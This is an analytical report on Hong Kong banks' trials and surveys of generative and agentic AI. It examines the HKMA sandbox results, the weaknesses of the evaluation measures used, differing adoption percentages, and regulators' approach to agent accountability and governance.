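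Preparing the data often took at least as much time and money as training the model. One bank building a chatbot in English and in traditional and simplified Chinese copied questions and answers from its public website by hand. A small trial model performed unevenly across the languages, so the bank used the English set to generate matching Chinese versions. It then tested the model on questions that weren't in its training data, added material where the model did badly, and had experts check alternative phrasings that other language models proposed. Using one source keeps the languages consistent, but an error in the English will also appear in the Chinese unless a reviewer catches it.

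The HKMA advises banks to hold back some data for testing. Banks typically used 70% or 80% for training and divided the rest between adjusting the model and a final test. A model can do well on its training data and fail on new examples, so testing it on the training data would prove little.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Several banks used low-rank adaptation, which leaves most of the model unchanged and trains a small set of added values. One bank found that this lowered accuracy by less than 3% compared with retraining the whole model and needed much less hardware.

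Smaller models also saved resources. A model with 14 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) took about half as long to answer as one with 32 billion and achieved around 80% of its performance. The HKMA recommends the smaller model for uses that include live customer enquiries. This recommendation is debatable, because live enquiries are the use in which a mistake is most likely to reach a customer before an employee sees it.

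Banks also had to decide what counted as a good output, and some of their measures were weak. One bank fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples to write reports of suspicious transactions. Its scores on two standard measures, which run from 0 to 1, rose from below 0.02 with better instructions alone to above 0.86 after fine-tuning. These measures mostly count how far the wording overlaps with a report written by a person, so the scores show that the model learned to write like the bank's investigators, but not that its facts were right. A draft that gave HK$1.5 million instead of HK$15 million would score almost the same.

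Another bank trained a small model to find investment opportunities in the news, using reasoning written by a larger model. A large model acting as judge chose the final version over its predecessor in about 70% of 500 test cases. Part of the evaluation also used a large model's analysis as the reference answer. That part tests how well the small model imitates a large one, and the bank would need later market outcomes to know whether either had found a good investment.

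A third bank had a more useful result with a model that checked whether information from different sources concerned the same person or company, and could answer "not sure". The "not sure" answers were unreliable because the training data contained too few ambiguous cases. The bank sent cases above a set level of uncertainty to a compliance expert and used the expert's decisions to improve the model. This focused people's time on the cases most likely to need human review.

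### The measured results

None of the five efficiency gains in the September 2024 paper came from a bank. The sandbox report does have figures from banks:

- The time needed to prepare suspicious transaction reports and case narratives fell by 30–80%.
- Processing a memo took about five minutes instead of a day.
- Producing "high-quality outputs" took 60% less time than by hand.
- Users rated 86% of outputs favourably.
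- Users rated more than 70% of credit assessment outputs as valuable references.

One bank also analysed all its case narratives, where it had previously checked only a sample.

The HKMA doesn't give the number of documents or users behind these figures, or explain how the banks measured the old process. It isn't clear whether the times include checking the output. The range of 30–80% is also very wide. A report that used to take five hours would now take anywhere from one hour to three and a half.

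User ratings are a poor substitute for error rates, since a reader can like a well-written summary that leaves out an important fact. The HKMA lists the hallucination rate as a measure for evaluating chatbots but publishes no such rate from the trials. The trials show that banks could build working systems and that some staff found them useful, which is much less than the HKMA's claim that the sandbox has "conclusively demonstrated" the technology's potential to redefine banking.

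### Later trials and the assessment toolkit

The second round was larger, with 27 use cases from 20 banks and 14 technology partners, according to the Digital Policy Office. Some banks used one AI system to check another's output. This makes it easier to check every answer, but two models with similar training may miss the same errors.

The trials had finished by 15 October 2026, when the HKMA published its ART (accountability, resilience and trust) framework, according to *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI* (卢, 2026). The HKMA called the trial results positive. HSBC had tested a tool that turns text into sign language and another that detects deepfake photographs and altered identity documents.

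Sandbox++ extends the programme beyond banking. The HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA, which regulate banking, securities, insurance and pensions in Hong Kong, launched it on 5 March 2026 in their *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox*. The Hong Kong Government announced the participants in August and said technical trials would begin later in the year.

The HKMA is also working with the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the Saudi Central Bank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to develop a toolkit for assessing AI. The HKMA's chief executive, Eddie Yue, said on 4 September 2026 that the toolkit would help banks and regulators judge whether a particular use of AI was reliable. The partners planned to test a prototype in the next quarter and hoped to launch the toolkit in early 2027, according to 香港中通社's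 *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (2026).

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* (2025) describes a toolkit of methods that show which factors influenced a model's decision and how easily the decision would change. For example, a supervisor could raise an applicant's income slightly and see whether a refusal became an approval. Banks would remain responsible for explaining their models, and the project doesn't aim to set definitive standards.

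These methods suit a model that approves loans or flags fraud better than they suit a chatbot. A supervisor can test a loan model's single decision by changing one input at a time. A chatbot's answer may contain several claims, and knowing which words in the question influenced it won't show whether the early-withdrawal penalty it quotes is correct. The bank still has to check the answer against its current terms.

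## The surveys of 2025 and 2026

The sandbox trials involved only selected banks, so they can't show how common generative AI is. HKIMR surveyed the wider financial industry for reports in April 2025 and November 2026. The share of surveyed firms involved with generative AI rose from 75% to 90%, though both figures include firms that had not started using it. Between the two reports, the HKMA published a survey of banks that covered all kinds of AI.

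### HKIMR's April 2025 report

HKIMR surveyed 55 firms in banking, insurance, and wealth and asset management between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Fintech News Hong Kong's *Adoption of GenAI Rises in Hong Kong’s Financial Sector* (2025). About 41 of them, or 75%, had at least one generative AI use in place, were piloting or designing one, or were exploring where to invest. Neither Fintech News Hong Kong nor the Hong Kong Academy of Finance, which announced the results, gives the share of firms already using a tool or separate rates for banks, insurers and asset managers.

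People defined the 75% figure more narrowly as they repeated it. The day after the release, Darryl Chan, an HKMA deputy chief executive, told a conference that 75% of the firms had implemented generative AI or were piloting and designing uses. He didn't mention the firms that were only exploring it. PaySpace Magazine's *Hong Kong’s Finance Sector Embraces GenAI* reported that 75% had designed or implemented at least one use, which sounds even more like a rate of actual use.

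Press reports also differ on what the firms expected next. The academy and Chan both said that 87% expected to be using or exploring the technology within three to five years, while PaySpace Magazine reported 90%. The official figure of 87% is about 48 of the 55 firms, seven more than at the time of the survey. It suggests that about seven firms did not expect even to be exploring the technology by 2028 or later.

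The rate was 83% among large firms and 63% among small ones. If HKIMR put every firm in one of those two groups, the overall rate of 75% means that about 60% of the sample, or 33 firms, were large and 22 were small. Each small firm would then account for 4.5 percentage points of the small firms' rate, so the 20-point gap would be equivalent to the answers of four or five small firms. A higher rate among large firms is plausible given the cost of testing, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

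Virtual assistants for employees were the most common use. The customer-facing uses were chatbots and sales and marketing. No retail bank had listed a generative AI chatbot for customers in the HKMA's May 2024 survey, so some banks may have launched one since, or the chatbots could belong to insurers. Chan said most institutions were still at an early stage and used the technology mainly for internal work.

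### The risks firms named in 2025

HKIMR asked firms what they considered when managing the risks of generative AI. In the sample of 55 firms, 95% cited accuracy and performance, 65% transparency and explainability, and 64% data privacy and security. The last two differ by only one firm, so their order is not meaningful. In the HKMA's 2024 interviews, firms' main compliance fear had been that confidential information would leak.

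When the institute also asked which cybersecurity risks generative AI creates or makes worse, firms most often chose deepfakes and artificial identities (75%) and phishing (60%). Both are mainly tools for criminals, and a bank will face them whether or not it adopts generative AI.

Dependence on outside suppliers is not among the top three considerations or the obstacles the academy mentions, which are accuracy, privacy, security, resources and talent. Its absence is only weak evidence that firms thought it harmless, since a single firm has little reason to ask how many competitors use the same supplier.

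The academy calls HKIMR's recommendations "considerations" for responsible adoption. Chan picked out transparency, data privacy and governance, which are also headings in the HKMA's August 2024 circular. HKIMR expected cheaper models and contact with regulators to help more firms adopt the technology.

### AI of any kind in banks

The HKMA's *Fintech Adoption* (2025), published in July, gives the best figure for banks alone in this period. That January, the HKMA sent a questionnaire to all licensed banks with significant operations in Hong Kong, including every retail bank and the major foreign branches. It received 56 submissions covering 58 institutions, because some banks in the same group answered together. It found that 75% had adopted AI, up from 59% in 2022.

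The July 2025 figure of 75% is easy to confuse with two other 75% figures, the one for BDAI in the May 2024 survey and HKIMR's for generative AI. It covers banks that had already adopted AI of any kind, so a bank using only a fraud detection model from 2018 would count.

Generative AI is a kind of AI, so if the banks answered consistently, the July figure means that no more than 75% of them could have adopted it by January 2025. The true share was probably much lower, because banks had used older AI widely for years.

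The HKMA completed its 2022 assessment in June, five months before the release of ChatGPT. It links the growth since then to its own programme for promoting financial technology. That programme may have helped, but banks would have become more interested in AI after ChatGPT anyway, and the HKMA has no comparison group of banks outside the programme. It also doesn't say how many respondents there were in 2022 or how many answered both times. The 2022 exercise covered current and planned adoption, and it isn't clear whether the 59% includes plans.

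AI was still less widespread than financial technology (fintech) in general. According to the HKMA's *Fintech Promotion Blueprint*, the same 2025 survey found that 95% of banks, including all retail banks, had adopted some form of fintech to digitise their operations. The HKMA noted that some of this technology was at a basic or intermediate level.

Banks named cost most often as an obstacle (75%, again), followed by the risks of new technology (73%) and the difficulty of connecting it to existing systems (71%). Privacy and cybersecurity were named by 61%, and talent shortages and regulation by 59% each. These answers concern financial technology as a whole. The HKMA adds that cost was a particular problem for smaller institutions.

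Only 13% of the banks relied entirely on outside vendors, while 32% developed most of their technology themselves and 46% used a balanced mix. These figures suggest less dependence on vendors than the May 2024 finding that most generative AI applications were off-the-shelf products, but they may understate it, because a bank can build a chatbot in-house around a language model that it rents from a large supplier. If several banks rent the same model, they share a dependence that the 13% figure doesn't measure.

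The HKMA used language models, running on its own premises, to help review the banks' written answers. It doesn't describe how it checked the models' output. The percentages presumably come from multiple-choice questions and would be unaffected by any errors in it, but the more general observations may depend partly on that output.

### HKIMR's November 2026 report

HKIMR published its second report on 17 November 2026 under a Chinese title that translates as "From Assistance to Autonomy". It commissioned a survey and in-depth interviews between January and July 2026, and the respondents included financial institutions and technology suppliers. According to 东方财富网's *香港金融服务业人工智能应用* (2026), 90% of the institutions had adopted generative AI or planned to, up from 75% in 2025.

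Firms in the first survey expected to reach 87% in three to five years. Less than two years later, the second survey found a figure above that level. Either firms moved faster than they had predicted, or the two surveys counted them differently, or both.

The report concentrates on regulatory compliance, where 86% of institutions used generative AI or planned to. Nearly every firm interested in the technology therefore wanted it for compliance too. In the HKMA's 2024 interviews, only two of 16 organisations used it to monitor regulation and four to check customers' risks. Compliance departments read and write many documents, so a large increase is plausible. But firms can easily say they plan to use a tool, and 东方财富网 does not report how many of the 86% already had one running for compliance.

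### Agentic AI

HKIMR also asked about agentic AI, which plans and carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. If a customer disputes a fee, an ordinary generative AI tool might draft a reply, while an agent might look up the account, decide that the customer is right, refund the fee and send the reply.

For agentic AI, the institute reported use and plans separately. It found that 13% of institutions had adopted the technology and another 56% planned to. Adding the two together, as in the generative AI figure, would have given a rate of 69%, more than five times the share using it.

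The securities regulator, the SFC, surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed affiliates in Hong Kong. According to Now財經台's *【證監調查】30%機構已用代理型AI 95%料未來1年加快應用* (2026), 30% had adopted agentic AI and 25% were trying it out. If the percentages refer to the groups, that is six and five groups. The 30% is higher than HKIMR's 13%, probably in part because the SFC chose large institutions.

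Differing definitions of agentic AI may explain some of the rest. The groups told the SFC that they used agentic AI for finding information, preparing content, developing software, running operational workflows and some trading-related work. Summarising, drafting and coding were already the main uses of ordinary generative AI in the HKMA's May 2024 survey. If a tool searches three databases and drafts a memo, one firm may call it an agent and another a chatbot. Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise in *An agentic bank?* taking banks' claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt" for this reason, and because banks have no clear way to measure the return on their investment.

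HKIMR's respondents named these challenges in adopting agentic AI, as listed in the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *金融學院籲金融及教育界反思人才培訓* (2026):

| Challenge | Financial institutions |
|---|---|
| Explainability | 54% |
| Operational disruption | 54% |
| Accountability | 49% |
| Governance | 41% |
| Limits of infrastructure | 38% |
| Fairness and ethics | 33% |

Enoch Fung, who heads the academy, described explainability as a problem with staff. The term usually means being able to tell why a model produced a particular output, but Fung was describing employees who use AI to calculate something or write a report, can't explain the result, and so can't properly take responsibility for it. He recommended training people in the duties of their own jobs and in communication, as well as in technology. This should help employees who could have checked the work and didn't, but it will do little if the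 agent took twenty steps and the bank kept no record of them.

On operational disruption, Fung talked mainly about cybersecurity and warned firms against treating risk management as a checklist. An agent could also cause disruption without any attack. If it misreads a rule for matching payments, it may repeat the mistake across thousands of accounts before an employee checks one.

Suppliers gave more technical answers, naming the complexity of coordinating systems (63%), combining data (50%) and getting systems to work together (50%). These percentages would fit a group of only eight suppliers, so they may reflect very few opinions.

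Paul Chan, Hong Kong's financial secretary, said on 2 November 2026 that AI agents could carry out tasks but that the institutions deploying them remained responsible, according to Now財經台's *陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任* (2026). Earlier that year, Raymond Chan, the HKMA's head of enforcement, said the HKMA would never accept a bank's excuse that a machine had caused a failure in its controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). Although the bank is accountable to the regulator, it still has to decide which of its employees answers for an agent's actions, and how much it can recover from the supplier if the agent goes wrong. That may be why almost half of the institutions still named accountability as a challenge.

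### The HKMA's discussion paper and smaller banks

The HKMA launched Project SAGE on 2 November 2026 to study how AI agents might perform financial tasks. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026) lists shopping, companies' cash management and payments between machines as possible uses. The project also covers ways to establish an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. On the same day, Eddie Yue, the HKMA's chief executive, mentioned a discussion paper to collect the industry's views on regulating banks' use of agentic AI.

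Three weeks later, Lai (2026) reported in the Risk.net article *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that the industry had welcomed the "latest HKMA paper" but that smaller banks could struggle with model governance. The paper is very probably the *Discussion Paper on Agentic A.I. Governance in the Banking Sector*, since the HKMA's October framework dealt with AI more generally and the report of 17 November came from HKIMR.

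Model governance means keeping track of the models a bank uses, validating and monitoring them, and deciding who may approve changes. Much of this work costs a small bank as much as a large one, and an agent is likely to need more of it because the bank has to test what the agent does as well as what it writes. The concern about smaller banks is therefore reasonable, and it is consistent with the gap HKIMR reported between large and small firms and with the HKMA's remark about cost.

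The paper sets out preliminary views and for now creates no new obligations, according to Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable* (2026), a response that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill sent to the HKMA on 16 November. The HKMA proposes telling customers when they are dealing with an agent, offering human help and review, keeping meaningful human oversight and making the agent's actions traceable. Small banks can still argue for lighter requirements. In July 2025 the HKMA accepted that banks would need more targeted support with risk management and connecting new systems. Another form of help is the expanded sandbox, in which 30 institutions are to test 36 uses, according to Cheng's *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox* (2026).

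Thornhill's response is about customers, but her invented example helps in thinking about the two risks that HKIMR's respondents ranked first and third. A woman earns HK$24,000 a month in salary and HK$6,000 from a contract for services, and applies for a loan that requires a monthly income of HK$30,000. The bank's agent mistakes the contract payments for transfers between her own accounts and refuses her. If the refusal names the excluded payments, she can explain them and an employee can correct the error from ordinary bank records, without anyone needing to understand how the model works internally.

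In a second version, the agent makes no mistake. The bank has a rule against counting contracts that either side can end at short notice, and the applicant wants to know why. Explaining the model wouldn't answer her question. This is a problem of accountability, because the reviewer has to find the person responsible for the rule. A small bank that kept good records could handle both cases fairly cheaply, although Thornhill has not tested her proposals or measured their cost.

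### Comparing 39%, 75% and 90%

| | 39% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey by | HKMA | HKIMR | HKIMR |
| Date of survey | May 2024 | October 2024 to January 2025 | January to July 2026 |
| Population | Retail banks | Banks, insurers, wealth and asset managers | Financial institutions |
| Sample | 28 | 55 | Not reported by 东方财富网 |
| What counts | Adopting or planning to adopt | In use, piloting, designing or exploring investment | In use or planned |

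These three numbers rise from 39% to 90% in two years, but they are not directly comparable. The 39% covers only retail banks, while the 75% and 90% cover the wider industry. The 75% also explicitly includes firms that were only exploring generative AI. The 39% and 90% have the most similar wording. The HKMA's Chinese text, *就應用大數據分析及人工智能的消費者保障統計調查* (2024), counts banks that have applied generative AI or plan to, and 东方财富网 describes the 90% in nearly the same words.

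That difference could be large. A bank that had met two suppliers but made no decision could truthfully have told the HKMA in May 2024 that it had no plans and told HKIMR in October that it was exploring, which would raise the rate even though the bank had done nothing new.

Fintech News Hong Kong similarly called the 75% a significant increase on 38% in 2023. The 38% came from the software company Finastra and covered organisations that had started rolling out generative AI, which is a stricter test than exploring it. The Hong Kong Government (2024) also cited a 2023 figure of 38% as the highest among the markets surveyed. The HKMA's 39%, which is easy to confuse with that figure, comes from a different survey and includes plans.

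The overall adoption rate also depends on the mix of firms surveyed. In the first HKIMR survey, 83% of large firms and 63% of small ones counted as adopters. If large firms made up 80% of the next sample instead of 60%, the overall rate would rise from 75% to 79% (0.8 × 83 + 0.2 × 63) even if no firm had changed its behaviour. For a random sample of 55, the margin of error around 75% would be about 11 percentage points either way, and HKIMR's respondents may not have been a random sample.

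Use of generative AI almost certainly grew between 2024 and 2026. The same institute got a clearly higher figure the second time, and some firms had moved on to agents. But none of the three percentages measures the rate of use, so use could have grown much faster or slower than they suggest.
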